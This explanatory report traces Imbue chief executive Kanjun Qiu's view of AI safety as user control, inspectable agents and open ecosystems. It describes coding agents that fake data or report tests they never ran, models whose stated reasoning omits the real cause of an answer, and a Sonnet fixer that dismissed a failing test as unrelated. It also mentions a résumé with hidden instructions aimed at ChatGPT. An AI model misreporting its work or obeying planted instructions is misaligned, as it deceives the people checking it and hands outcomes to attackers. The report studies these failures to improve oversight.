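# Kanjun Qiu on AI safety as user control and trustworthy agents

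## Kanjun Qiu, Imbue and how her view of safety developed

Kanjun Qiu is the chief executive of Imbue, an AI company in San Francisco. She founded it as Generally Intelligent in 2021 with Josh Albrecht, now its chief technology officer. Imbue makes tools for writing code with AI, filtering social media and running personal software, and it lobbies for laws that would protect individuals from the companies that control AI. Qiu argues that people are safe with AI agents when they can see and change what the agents do, and own the agents. In 2022 her company treated safety mainly as a matter of scientific understanding, but her present view developed over the next three years.

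An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions towards a goal over several steps. A program that looks up an address, writes an email, sends it and follows up a week later is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the email on request is not. Imbue has worked most on coding agents, which write and edit software, run it and fix the errors.

Qiu and her colleagues divide agents according to who can change them. On a closed platform, the owner runs the agents on its own servers, sets the rules and decides what users may change. People can read, alter and run an open agent's code themselves, and they keep control of their data. The AI models underneath are separately open or closed. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), while the maker of a closed model keeps them private. An open agent can run on a closed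 model. Imbue describes its coding tool Sculptor as free, local and open source, but users still depend on a model provider, which can be any they like.

Qiu gives her views in her own words in interviews, talks and one central essay. Much of the other material is in the company's voice, and Albrecht wrote some of the most informative posts of 2026. A third colleague, Matt Boulos, heads policy and safety. The company's texts show what Qiu was willing to publish as chief executive, but they are weaker evidence of her personal reasoning than an interview.

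### Before Imbue

Qiu described her career in *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, a 2023 episode of the Latent Space podcast. She earned bachelor's and master's degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made circuit boards at its Media Lab that people can sew into clothing. She also wrote a book on the subject, hoping to draw in girls who thought they were good at crafts but not at programming. She then joined the file-storage company Dropbox and became its chief of staff. Albrecht recruited her from there to Ember, which developed a virtual-reality headset.

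Their second company, Sourceress, used AI for recruiting. Its software looked for people who might suit a job and helped the employer contact them. Language models could not yet write the messages, so a team of writers tailored them and the company automated part of the work. Qiu compared the company's commercial weakness to that of a dating service, because clients stopped paying once they had filled the job. Employers wanted to know that the software had vetted the candidates properly and picked them for a reason. Qiu told Latent Space that this experience shaped Imbue's work on interfaces. She said trust was one of the biggest problems with agents that pursue longer goals, because a user has to know whether the agent "actually" thought the situation through.

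The idea for the new company dates from late 2019 and early 2020. Qiu knew two of the lead authors on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and could see that larger models were starting to work. Around the same time, researchers had success on both images and text with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels. Qiu took this as a sign that computers might learn much as people do. She compared the prospect to the arrival of cheap energy, which had freed people from carrying water and chopping wood. People still had to sit in front of a computer at every step, and she wanted one that could pay bills and plan travel unattended. In this account, she first wanted to free people's time, and the question of who would control such a computer came later.

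### 2022: safety through scientific understanding

Generally Intelligent emerged from stealth in October 2022 after a $20 million funding round, according to Verdict. The founders' team announced the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on risks from AI. The announcement called a better scientific understanding of neural networks and of learning agents "critical to the development of safe AI systems". The company also expressed enthusiasm for the approach of Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic, who works on interpretability, the attempt to find out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. The company did not state its reasoning, but presumably engineers who do not know how a system learned its behaviour cannot tell when that behaviour will fail.

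On the same day, the company released part of Avalon, a simulator for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards through trial and error. Academic labs have much less computing power than companies, and a fast simulator would let them study how agents generalise to new situations and how robust they are. The company also thought the release was safe because it did not intend skills from the simulated world to transfer to the real one, and because researchers could do basic science on Avalon without building very large models or advancing the capabilities of the strongest AI systems.

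Forum readers were familiar with that second consideration, and writing for them may have influenced the post's emphasis. On Imbue's own site, *Introducing Generally Intelligent* led with the goal of developing generally capable agents with human-like intelligence. Existing systems struggled to learn from others, extrapolate safely or keep learning from small amounts of data, and the company believed such gaps stood in the way of safe general-purpose AI. Both posts treat safety as a property of the agent, which is safe if it behaves reliably. The forum post doesn't discuss who should own agents or be able to alter them. Both posts are company statements, so they show the lab's public position in 2022 but not how far Qiu's private concerns already went beyond it.

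### 2023 and 2024: reasoning models and the user's goals

On 7 September 2023 the company changed its name to Imbue and announced a $200 million funding round at a valuation of over $1 billion. PYMNTS and Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Imbue on the deal, both reported these figures. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, led the round, according to a press report on the site of the investment firm Threshold. The chipmaker Nvidia also took part. Imbue later added $12 million from Amazon's Alexa Fund and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Qiu later criticized concentrated power in technology, though her company has taken money from large technology firms. *We build tools that put software under your control*, Imbue's page about itself, lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic,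 among the company's advisers and investors.

Imbue had a cluster of about 10,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time, and was training models of more than 100 billion parameters for reasoning. It defined reasoning broadly, to include coping with uncertainty, asking questions, weighing plans and dropping those that fail. Qiu told VentureBeat that reasoning was "the core blocker to agents that work really well". But she also told Latent Space that even with a model that reasoned well, perhaps half or more of the work was in making agents reliable enough for a user to trust.

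The announcement also included a new statement on safety, in which Imbue wrote that safety was largely a result of good engineering, understanding and regulation, and that it worked on all three. Its work on understanding continued the 2022 scientific programme as a search for fundamental laws of deep learning. For regulation, it was developing tools to help policymakers sort through competing proposals. On engineering, Imbue said it would build agents that reason in natural language and take their direction entirely from their end users' goals. This was a step towards Qiu's later position, but users would still have to rely on Imbue to build agents that served them.

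The same text included other parts of her later view, stated more hopefully. Imbue wanted to revive "the dream of the personal computer", a machine that gives its owner freedom, and eventually to let anyone build their own agents. At the time, it built coding agents for its own staff and had no plans to turn them into a product.

In an undated post from after the renaming, Imbue warned that the fairly small community of people who build AI systems might shape them too much. It proposed a "big tent", a forum where people from many disciplines could debate how to build and deploy AI. The forum would widen the discussion but would not give anyone outside the companies control over an agent.

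In June 2024 Imbue described how it had trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, and released tools and evaluation data for other developers. Imbue's dated index of posts lists no later post about training another large model of its own. Qiu's public appearances from the same period have titles such as "Agency in the age of AI" (August 2024) and "Human agency vs. 'agentic' AI" (January 2025). Agency, meaning a person's power to direct their own life, was already a theme for her in 2023, when she told Latent Space that her friends would call her "obsessed" with it.

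### 2025: the change of view

Qiu (2025) explained the change in *Empowering humans in the age of AI* on 25 May 2025. She wrote that Imbue had at first expected agents that automate people's computer tasks to "naturally distribute power", but that she and her colleagues came to doubt this because whoever builds an agent controls how it makes decisions about its user's life. She now saw the core challenge of AI as "managing how it shifts power", and concluded that people needed to be able to create, customise and control their own AI tools.

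This changes what counts as a safe agent. In the posts of 2022 and 2023, an agent was safe if it was robust and did what its makers understood it to do. Under the new standard, an agent could meet those conditions and still harm its user if its builder had made it to serve the builder's interests. Better reasoning and better science would not remove the problem, and might make such an agent more effective.

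The essay's page lists a revision date of 30 April 2026, so the wording may differ in places from the May 2025 text. Qiu writes that she and her colleagues founded the company so that humans would "remain at the helm" of powerful AI. That may well have been their intention in 2021, but the launch post on the forum described the aim in terms of safe, robust and capable systems. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Qiu believed when she wrote it than of what the founders believed four years earlier.

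The product that accompanied this change was Sculptor, an environment for coding agents that Imbue first announced in April 2025 as an early research version. Sculptor runs code in a sandbox, an isolated space where mistakes do no damage, and lets users check and correct the agents' work. The full release followed that autumn. Imbue dates its announcement to 26 September, while Albrecht places the launch in early October. In 2023 Imbue had no intention of selling coding agents, but Sculptor was now its main product. Qiu connected it to her larger aim through software quality. AI tools already allowed people to create a program by describing it, but the results broke easily and were hard to extend. If the tools included the habits of good engineers, such as testing and careful management of changes, many more people could make software that lasted. Sculptor's first users were still engineers,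 and reaching the wider public remained a goal for later.

### 2026: many small open projects

In a post that Imbue published on 30 January 2026, Albrecht wrote that he had told staff at the start of the year that he and Qiu had both become disillusioned with the company. During 2025, new models and rival products had appeared so fast that they doubted whether a research company could make anything people would use. They responded with long hours, metrics and lists of features. Sculptor did find regular users, which Albrecht considered a success for a first product. But over the winter holiday, he and Qiu each concluded that Imbue had drifted into the routines of an ordinary start-up and lost sight of its purpose, which he described as increasing human agency.

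Albrecht proposed replacing the single, top-down product with smaller open projects. Staff would suggest the projects, and one person would be responsible for every decision on each. His reasons were partly about morale and partly practical, since AI tools had made it much quicker to ship software. The account of Qiu's disillusionment comes from him. He did not present the reorganisation as a new view of AI safety, but his aims for the projects connect to her argument. They included spreading power more widely and promoting open software, open agents and open data.

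In a March 2026 post, Imbue reported that it was running a dozen projects in parallel, with a team the same size as the one that had worked on a single product a year earlier. Several came out that spring, including Vet, which checks the work of coding agents for mistakes, mngr, which runs hundreds of agents at once, and Bouncer, which filters a user's feed on the social network X. In the March post, Qiu, Albrecht, their colleague Ashley Zhang and the rest of the team wrote that the future of the technology depended on whether "open agents win over closed platforms".

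Qiu stated the position herself when she opened an event at Imbue's office, in remarks that Imbue published on 11 April 2026. She said the company's mission was to "make tech serve humans" and that it was working towards an open agent ecosystem to counter monopoly power. She expected agents to begin making decisions on people's behalf, and representing them, by about the end of the year. Her goal was to increase the share of people whose agents are "fully aligned to them", express their values and belong to them. In AI research, alignment usually means making a system pursue its intended goals. In Qiu's phrase, those are the individual user's goals.

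By the autumn Imbue had returned to the language of its 2023 announcement. On 1 October 2026 it published "Personal Computing 2.0", in which Albrecht called for "a personal computing revolution". In early November the products on its home page, *Your tools should work for you, not the company that built them*, fitted the same theme. They were Bouncer; Cloud in a Bottle, a tool for hosting one's own software; and Studio, which had a waiting list and which Imbue advertised as a way to "reimagine your personal computer". The page also quoted a sentence from Qiu's 2025 essay and linked to the full text, so Imbue was still using the essay as a statement of its purpose about eighteen months after she wrote it.

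Imbue followed on 18 November with a history of Sculptor, "Bitter lessons we learned from building an open-source coding agent". The company compared Sculptor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and said the difference was that users can customise Sculptor.

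## What makes an agent trustworthy: seeing, checking and changing what it does

A person who gives an agent a long task usually sees the result but little of how the agent reached it. Qiu had faced this problem at her recruiting company, Sourceress. She told Latent Space in 2023 that the company tried to make a product people could trust but "never really fully got there".

The agents Imbue had built for its own engineers had the same problem. "The agents don't work," Qiu said, except on very small jobs such as changing the colour of a button. The agent that wrote tests often went off course, and she wanted to know why it had written a particular test and whether it had detected that the code called another function. Coding agents have since become far more capable. According to Imbue's *How to usefully run 1,000 agents in parallel* (2026), one person can now build in a weekend what once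 took twenty engineers months. That person sees a much smaller share of the work, so Qiu's question about trust matters more than it did in 2023.

### Asking, seeing, forking and testing

Qiu's remarks in the interview can be combined into a loop, though she did not present a formal method. The agent asks the user about risky choices. The user reviews the agent's steps, changes one and reruns the task from there. A person or a program then tests the result.

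Qiu counts knowing when to ask as part of reasoning. An agent that checks every step with its user saves little time, so she wanted questions in "higher risk situations", such as when an agent is about to book a flight. She gave no formula, but under a simple rule from decision theory, an agent should ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the interruption. If an agent estimates a 5% chance that it has the wrong date for a $600 non-refundable ticket, the expected loss is $30, which justifies a ten-second question, while the same doubt about the font of a draft letter would not. Because the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of the chance of a mistake, an agent that is wrong but certain will not ask.

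The second part, seeing the steps, explains why Imbue wanted agents to reason in natural language. Its early agents in the Avalon simulator learned through rewards alone. They could climb hand over hand and open doors with several switches, but they could not plan, and they left no readable account of their decisions. Qiu said the language was much more important for the human user than for the agent. She thought agents without readable steps would probably work one day, but that people should not want them, because users need to be able to step in while an agent is still deciding what to do. Imbue's *Why AI agents dont work (yet)* (2023) quotes her as adding that inspectability also matters for the "power and capability" of the systems.

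Forking a run means copying it at some step, changing something and letting the copy continue. Suppose an agent planning a trip takes "cheap" to mean the lowest fare and discards every direct flight. The user can go back to that step, add a limit on total travel time and compare the two itineraries. Imbue had an internal interface that let people fork runs and edit the prompt or the plan. Qiu said that changing an agent's reasoning and seeing what it concluded instead helped her understand its assumptions. She also thought that the user has to be "willing to be convinced". She thought chat was a primitive way to do any of this, and compared it to the ruled notepad lines in early word processors, which designers included because people knew them from paper.

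The last part is testing. Qiu discussed it in an episode of NVIDIA's podcast that Imbue's *Transforming AI agents into personal collaborators* introduced in December 2024. According to NVIDIA's *Imbue’s Kanjun Qiu Shares Insights on How to Build Smarter AI Agents*, she said it is hard to verify that AI outputs are correct and that Imbue was using post-training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to improve verification. By April 2025, Imbue was building checks into a product called Sculptor. "AI agents can write code—but how do we know if it's good?" Qiu wrote in a post about Sculptor that Imbue shared that month.

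### How Sculptor applies the loop to code

Sculptor has some version of all four parts. Before an agent writes any code, the user can start a question-and-answer session that produces a specification. For a bug, Imbue says the agent asks the user how to reproduce it, writes tests that fail because of it, and then changes the code until they pass. This gives the user some evidence that the bug was real and that the change fixed it, at least in the cases the tests cover. The user has to start these sessions with a command, whereas in 2023 Qiu wanted the agent to judge for itself when to ask.

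Each agent works on its own copy of the code. Imbue's *The missing UI for Claude Code* describes an earlier version that put each agent in a separate container and had a "Pairing Mode" for switching between agents to test their changes. In the current version, each agent has its own terminal and its own branch, a line of work that leaves the main code untouched. The user reads the agent's "diff", which shows the lines it changed, and decides whether to merge the work. Forking was available by October 2025, when Imbue's *Changelog* (2025) listed a fix for crashes it caused.

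Albrecht (2025) explained the reasoning behind the design in *Beyond the Prototype*. He argued that before shipping agent-written code, a team needs evidence of how it behaves, which immediate checks, explicit specifications and safer testing can supply. Earlier that year, he said in a talk summarised in Imbue's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2025) that entirely hands-off systems often give users a poor experience.

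Users can still miss problems when they review a diff. In *Vet*, a short post, Imbue engineer Laack describes agents that hit an obstacle and silently put in fake data, or that report passing tests they never ran. Vet, the company's checking tool, looks for discrepancies between the code and the user's conversation with the agent. It has 34 built-in guides to what it should detect, which users can add to or replace, so they can change the checker as well as the agent.

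Qiu's loop suits code well because users can easily throw away a bad branch and run tests in seconds, and most of Sculptor's users are engineers who can read a diff. But when an agent sends an email or buys a ticket, it affects the world immediately, and forking the run afterwards does not undo the action. For such tasks, the user has to rely much more on the agent asking first.

### The user and the person affected

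In October 2025 Qiu extended the requirement beyond the person who runs the agent. She said on The Verge's podcast Decoder that AI and software need to be "explainable and controllable by the people it affects" (transcript published as Imbue's *Closed vs. open AI ecosystems*, 2025). In her view, people should be able to know how a system makes its decisions and to change that process.

She connected this to what she calls modifying at the point of use, in which people change software while using it by describing the change in ordinary language. She had made a similar point the year before in Imbue's *Reinventing AI agents* (2024), where she defined empowerment as people feeling that they know how to customise a tool to their needs. Her example on Decoder was a doctor whose electronic medical record system requires them to fill in fields that don't suit their work, a source of burnout for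 many doctors. In the future Qiu envisions, the doctor would tell an agent what to change, and the agent would rewrite that part of the program on the spot.

Qiu argues that users know best what they need. That is convincing for the layout of a screen, but other people also depend on a medical record. If a surgeon removes an allergy field because it slows them down, the patient and the next doctor suffer for it. A sensible design would let doctors change how they enter and view information, while the hospital controls what the record must contain. Qiu did not discuss how to divide control between them.

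In job screening, the user and the person affected are different people. Decoder's guest host, Hayden Field, raised a New York Times story about a job applicant who hid instructions in his résumé telling ChatGPT to rate him as exceptionally well qualified. Qiu, who at Sourceress had seen people try to game such systems, blamed the arms race on black-box decisions and the lack of recourse for the people they affect.

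Suppose an employer uses an agent to shortlist 40 people from 500 applicants. The employer is the user and can go through Qiu's whole loop of seeing, checking and changing what the agent does, but the applicants can do very little.

| | The employer | A rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the steps | Reads the criteria, and the score and stated reasons for each applicant | Sees the rejection |
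| Changing and rerunning | Drops a criterion, such as "no gaps in employment", and compares the shortlists | Rewrites the résumé and guesses what counted |
| Testing the result | Compares how often the agent selects people from different groups | Knows one outcome |
| Leaving | Buys another system | Applies elsewhere, perhaps to a firm with the same system |

So an agent can be fully open to its user and still be opaque to the person applying for the job. Qiu's wording covers the applicant, but it cannot apply literally, because if 500 applicants could change the criteria, each would choose ones they meet. Publishing the criteria in full could also make them easier to game. A more workable version starts from Qiu's comparison with human decisions. A person rejected by a human recruiter can say "I think you misunderstood". For an automated decision, the equivalent would be a specific reason,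 a chance to correct wrong facts and someone with the authority to reconsider. Applicants could then challenge decisions about themselves, but the employer would still control the system.

Qiu also suggested that better models might reduce bias. Field had brought up an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from ten years of résumés to favour men and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Qiu did not think anyone at Amazon had intended this, but said they "couldn't see it very well". A more general model understands more about the world, so it might detect that a screening system was disadvantaging a minority and flag it, or analyse the results afterwards.

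The second use is easier to rely on because it doesn't depend on the screening agent's own account of what it did. If 300 men and 200 women apply and the agent shortlists 30 men and 10 women, it has selected 10% of the men and 5% of the women. That gap gives the employer a reason to look at the criteria, though it does not prove discrimination. Relying on a general model to spot bias during screening is riskier, because the model may have picked up prejudices from its training text. Both methods also depend on the employer wanting to know about bias, since applicants don't have the data to run the comparison themselves.

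### When agents ask, and what is left for the user

Qiu's loop begins with an agent that involves its user at the right times. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this by measuring how far AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. It measures whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, defers important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Language models generated and checked the simulated user requests and scored the assistants' replies.

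Support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a model can score well in total and still have a serious weakness. More capable models did not consistently do better. This casts doubt on the hope that better reasoning alone will produce agents that ask at the right moments, but it fits Qiu's view that much of the work of making agents trustworthy lies outside the model. The benchmark tests 2025 models with simulated users, and it doesn't measure whether people can inspect or change an agent.

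The user's role also depends on how much the designers leave to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five such roles. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead but provides expertise and preferences when it asks. An approver hears from the agent only at risky or pre-agreed points. An observer watches the agent and can stop it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from how capable an agent is.

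The interface Qiu described in 2023 makes the user a collaborator. Sculptor's users can collaborate on the specification, but when they read a diff and decide whether to merge it, they are closer to approvers. All five roles describe the person the agent serves, so none of them fits the rejected job applicant.

### Whether the explanation matches the work

Readable steps help only if they reflect what the model did. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are well behind today's, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the experiment showed that a model can write plausible reasoning that leaves out the real cause of its answer.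 In the hiring example, an employer could read sensible reasons for every rejection while something else determined the scores.

In Qiu's own account, forking is the best answer to doubts about an agent's stated reasons, because a user can change the fact the agent cited and see whether its answer changes. If an agent says it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, the employer can add five years to the résumé and run it again. Models give somewhat random answers, as Qiu noted in 2023, so the employer would need to run each version several times to tell a real effect from chance. Users can also find only the influences that someone thinks to test.

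Vet addresses a simpler kind of mismatch. A checker with access to the record of an agent's actions can catch a false report about whether the agent ran the tests, but it can't establish why the agent chose one design over another. The show notes for Qiu's June 2026 appearance on Possible, the podcast hosted by Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger, describe her as exploring how to build agents that are "systemically trustworthy, not just convincingly so". The wording is the podcast's, but the distinction matters because a fluent explanation can raise a user's trust without making the agent more reliable.

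### Review as agents multiply

Inspection takes time, and agents produce work faster than people can read it. An early tester of Sculptor, who had previously worked with some of Imbue's staff, wrote on Hacker News that their time had shifted from producing code to reviewing it, though they found the diffs and summaries helpful. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani reports figures from companies that sell tools in this market, which show that median review time rose by 441.5% and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. He warns that these companies have an interest in such numbers. He points out that nobody decided to stop reviewing, and that teams with disciplined engineering practices fared no better.

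Some teams have deliberately given up human review. Willison (2026) quotes a rule from a group at StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People there write specifications and test scenarios, and the agents work until the software meets both. This keeps the testing part of Qiu's loop, but people no longer see most of what the agents do.

Imbue has moved some way in the same direction. Its *A case study in testing with 100+ of Claude agents in parallel* explains how the company tests mngr, its tool for running many agents. Imbue turns a tutorial script into test functions, gives each function to a separate agent to run, debug and improve, and then combines the results. Nobody could follow a hundred agents step by step, so people have to choose which ones to inspect. According to Albrecht's description of mngr on Product Hunt, users can see which agents are waiting for them and connect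 to any agent mid-task to question or debug it.

Using AI to review AI is the obvious way to cope with the volume, and some evidence supports it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's critic models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers, although the models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

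Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports the company's own test, in which one agent fixed a problem in real software, a second reviewed the fix, and a third, the "fixer", acted on the review. The average benchmark score did not change significantly. In more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same, though Imbue says the fixers often improved the code in ways the benchmark did not measure. When Imbue tried 15 solutions that were already correct, the reviewer raised issues with eight, mostly missing tests, and the fixer broke one.

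In one case, Anthropic's stronger model, Opus, had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. The weaker Sonnet model added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which broke an existing test. It noted the failure, described it as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

Longer explanations made this worse for Sonnet, which changed 46 lines on average when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received a summary. In one task, the full reasoning led it to restructure eight files, and it went from passing 16 of 17 tests to passing 8. With the summary, it changed four lines and still passed 16. Opus changed about the same amount either way.

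Imbue found that a simple change to the instructions, allowing the fixer to skip issues it was unsure about, eliminated Sonnet's worst failures. The company recommends leaving the skipped issues to people and reviewing small changes as the agent works, before mistakes build up. This is its best answer to the problem of volume, and it returns to Qiu's first step, in which the agent judges its own uncertainty and refers hard cases to a human. The approach depends on the agent making that judgement well. In the colour example, Sonnet saw the failing test and dismissed it, so a person who looked only at skipped issues would have missed the fault.

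An engineer who did look could have traced the failing test to the new calculation. The doctor Qiu describes, who asks an agent to change the medical record system, probably couldn't trace a similar fault. The doctor can see whether the new form looks right, but would need tests written by someone else to find out whether the program still saves every allergy.

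## How AI shifts power, and the open agents Qiu proposes

The doctor in Qiu's example can at least ask an agent to rewrite the records program. The owner of a closed platform could refuse to allow that, and Qiu expects AI to make such owners much more powerful.

### From better software to steered users

In the 2025 essay and the Decoder interview that October, Qiu argues that AI makes software more capable and that, by default, the added power goes to the people who can build and own that software. In her account, owners want a return, which they get by selling to users or by selling users' attention and data to someone else. Users arrange their habits and relationships around the service until leaving becomes too hard. The owner can then steer them, because the agent knows a great deal about them and acts for them. Qiu writes that an agent built for profit or engagement might nudge people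 towards products that advertisers want to sell, seek access to private data because it is lucrative, or play on people's emotions to keep them engaged.

Qiu's account does not require anyone to be malicious. "People are not bad, incentives are bad," she said on Decoder, according to the transcript Imbue published. She traces the incentives to the cost of making software. Developers are expensive, so whoever pays them has to earn the money back. In Imbue's *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, an August 2025 podcast conversation with Matt Boulos, she said that software is therefore "either selling to us, or it's selling us to something".

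Lock-in matters because it determines how badly an agent's owner can treat users before they leave. Suppose switching to a rival agent would take time that a user values at $100, mostly to reconnect accounts and teach the new agent their preferences. The owner can make the service up to $100 worse, perhaps by booking hotels that pay it a commission, before switching becomes worthwhile. If the user could move everything in a minute, the owner could make the service only slightly worse before they had reason to leave. Qiu doesn't put numbers on lock-in, but several of her remedies would make leaving easier.

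Her main evidence comes from social media. She calls feeds "the first AI agent" because a feed selects what a person sees next and learns from how they react. The company that runs the feed sets its goal, which is usually to hold the user's attention. People can vote posts up or down, but they can't see how the feed weighs their votes. Qiu told Boulos that a feed can also gradually change what its users believe, because it supplies much of what they learn about the world.

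Boulos defended the people who keep scrolling, because their social lives are on these services. When he tried living without a phone or computer at law school, he missed parties because his friends arranged them by text. Qiu uses Boulos's word "resistibility" for how well people can resist a system that does not serve them. Americans in the civil rights movement could disobey unjust laws and eventually change them. Someone who dislikes a news algorithm can mute its notifications but has little power over the algorithm itself.

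Feeds show that a service can frustrate its users for years and still keep them. They are weaker evidence about paid agents, since advertisers fund most feeds while a subscription agent has to please its subscribers. Qiu would probably point to "enshittification", which she cited on Decoder. It is the writer Cory Doctorow's term for how platforms start out useful, lock their users in and then exploit them. If agents follow that pattern, their makers' good behaviour in the first years is a poor guide to how they will behave later.

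Qiu also worries that, because most people live on wages, power moves from workers to whoever owns the machines as machines take over tasks. She described this to Boulos as usefulness passing from her to her laptop, and in most jobs the employer owns the laptop. Workers also lose political power, because governments that depend on taxes have a reason to treat taxpayers well, and states funded by oil or gas have less reason to. She thinks the only stable outcome in the long run is for everyone to own systems that produce for them, though she said she was not sure how to get there.

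### Empowerment without control

The Decoder episode came out the week of OpenAI's annual developer event, where the company announced apps that run inside ChatGPT. Spotify, Zillow and Booking.com were among the first. Qiu compared the plan to iOS, Apple's phone software, because users would reach many other services through one company's interface. She expected OpenAI to police the apps well, since a healthy ecosystem was in its interest. But she objected that even good safeguards leave people without control over their "digital environments".

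Qiu separates empowerment from control. A tool empowers people if it lets them do something they could not do before, but they control it if they can decide how it works and nobody else can change the terms or take it away. OpenAI had presented an example in which the grocery chain Albertsons used OpenAI's agent builder to find out why ice cream sales were down and plan a recovery. Qiu called the builder "super empowering". But the agent runs on OpenAI's servers under OpenAI's rules, and Albertsons pays OpenAI to use it. If OpenAI raised its prices, Albertsons might have to accept the increase or rebuild the agent elsewhere.

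Imbue had just experienced this on a small scale. When it tried to register Sculptor with Apple's App Store, Apple banned the company. Qiu said lifting the ban took several days and a lot of string-pulling inside Apple. The example is trivial, as she said, but a developer who knew nobody at Apple would have had a harder time. The episode is weaker evidence on whether gatekeeping does more harm than good, since app stores also keep out malicious software.

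Qiu used Sora, OpenAI's new app for making and sharing AI-generated video, as an example of AI capabilities combined with platform incentives. Her friends at OpenAI had told her they wanted to create moments of joy. She thought that was a good aim, and she liked that the app let people without video skills express themselves. But she doubted that anyone could pursue both joy and maximum engagement, and she predicted that users would come to feel about Sora as many do about TikTok, where they spend three hours without meaning to. The app was only about a week old, so she based her prediction on older platforms.

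### Tools for building, filtering and getting paid

Qiu told Decoder that engineers can build technology in ways that spread power or concentrate it, though many people who worry about concentrated power look first to the law. With Boulos, she tried out the hypothesis from military history that muskets helped bring about democracy because they made large numbers of ordinary people matter, whereas armoured knights needed horses, stables and long training, which favoured a few rich rulers. She acknowledged that this was only one cause among many. Boulos replied that law still has to set limits, whatever people are tempted to do with the technology.

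Her first remedy is to let users build software. If people can create it by describing it, the power that comes from building no longer belongs only to companies that can afford developers. She compares the present to the 1960s, when computing enthusiasts expected everyone to share supercomputers through terminals. Researchers at Xerox PARC then developed the windows, files and folders that made personal computers usable, and Qiu thinks agents need similar inventions. Qiu herself wants tools that large companies have little reason to make because so few people would use them, including an agent that tracks local ballot measures and an app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese.

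Users who can build their own software can also credibly threaten to leave a platform. Qiu would replace her Twitter feed with one that favours friends and thoughtful topics, and she argues that platforms will have to treat users better once users can switch to their own versions.

She also proposes agents that screen out other people's agents, such as those that send spam. Imbue has built one, the feed filter Bouncer. Its developer, Millan Philipose, explains in Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026) that he had stopped using X's recommended feed because it made him angry, but then missed the local political news and the events where he had made friends. Bouncer's users type what they want removed, which can be a tone such as "arrogance" or "pessimism", and an AI model hides matching posts. X's algorithm then adjusts the feed because the user no longer looks at such posts.

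Bouncer weakens X's power to steer users, but it can only remove posts. X still chooses which posts reach the filter, so a user can't use Bouncer to see everything their friends wrote. Filters may also start a contest that nobody wins, like the "war of attrition" Qiu described between job applicants and hiring software. A spammer can run messages through the same filter until one passes, and a large company can make more attempts than one person can.

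Common Source, Imbue's third idea, would let users change a program's source while its makers still earn money. In Qiu's account, volunteers write open-source software for free and businesses profit from it without paying them. The makers of closed software get paid, but their users cannot change it. Makers paid under Common Source would have less need to sell attention or data. Qiu said in October 2025 that no such arrangement existed and that it would require new payment infrastructure and new policy.

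One difficulty is that anyone who can read and change a program can usually copy it for a friend, so makers would need a licence or a payment system that people respect. Another is that if a thousand users each alter their own copy, the maker's next update may not work with any of them. Qiu and the researcher Geoffrey Litt discussed Common Source and the problem of diverging copies on Imbue's podcast.

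### Access to data, and recourse

Qiu conceded to Boulos that "network effects are still there" even when software costs little to write. She cannot leave a social network and still reach everyone on it, and the same goes for marketplaces such as Uber and Airbnb. Her essay therefore also calls for laws that let people take their data out of companies' systems, so that their own agents can compete with the companies'.

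Boulos, who leads this work, gave Qiu the example of asking a friend to buy bananas. A supermarket can't insist that the customer come in person, but online services routinely refuse software that a customer sends. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Boulos (2025) proposed a right for people to use any tool they choose to access their own data and the systems they depend on. He pointed out that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce, which owns the messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop the AI search company Glean from using Slack data, while it negotiated access to other platforms for its own products.

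Boulos argues that existing American law doesn't fit the problem. Antitrust law corrects the abuses of monopolies, but blocking outside tools is common across the industry. Anti-discrimination law protects particular groups, but the platforms shut out everyone. He supports the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would make large platforms provide interfaces that would let outside agents examine and potentially remove a user's personal data. He says the bill is narrower than the right he proposes and that some state bills come closer.

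Experience in Europe partly supports this argument. After Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Italian competition authority and the European Commission quickly imposed interim measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*. Competition law can therefore work when a platform openly shuts out rivals. But according to the article, platforms that never open up keep rivals out without any scrutiny.

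An interface that lets in a loyal agent can also let in a dishonest one. The ACCESS Act was a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without authorisation and used it to target political advertising. Boulos says the bill leaves platforms free to protect their users, but a platform could cite security to keep out a competitor. Someone other than the platform would need to judge such claims.

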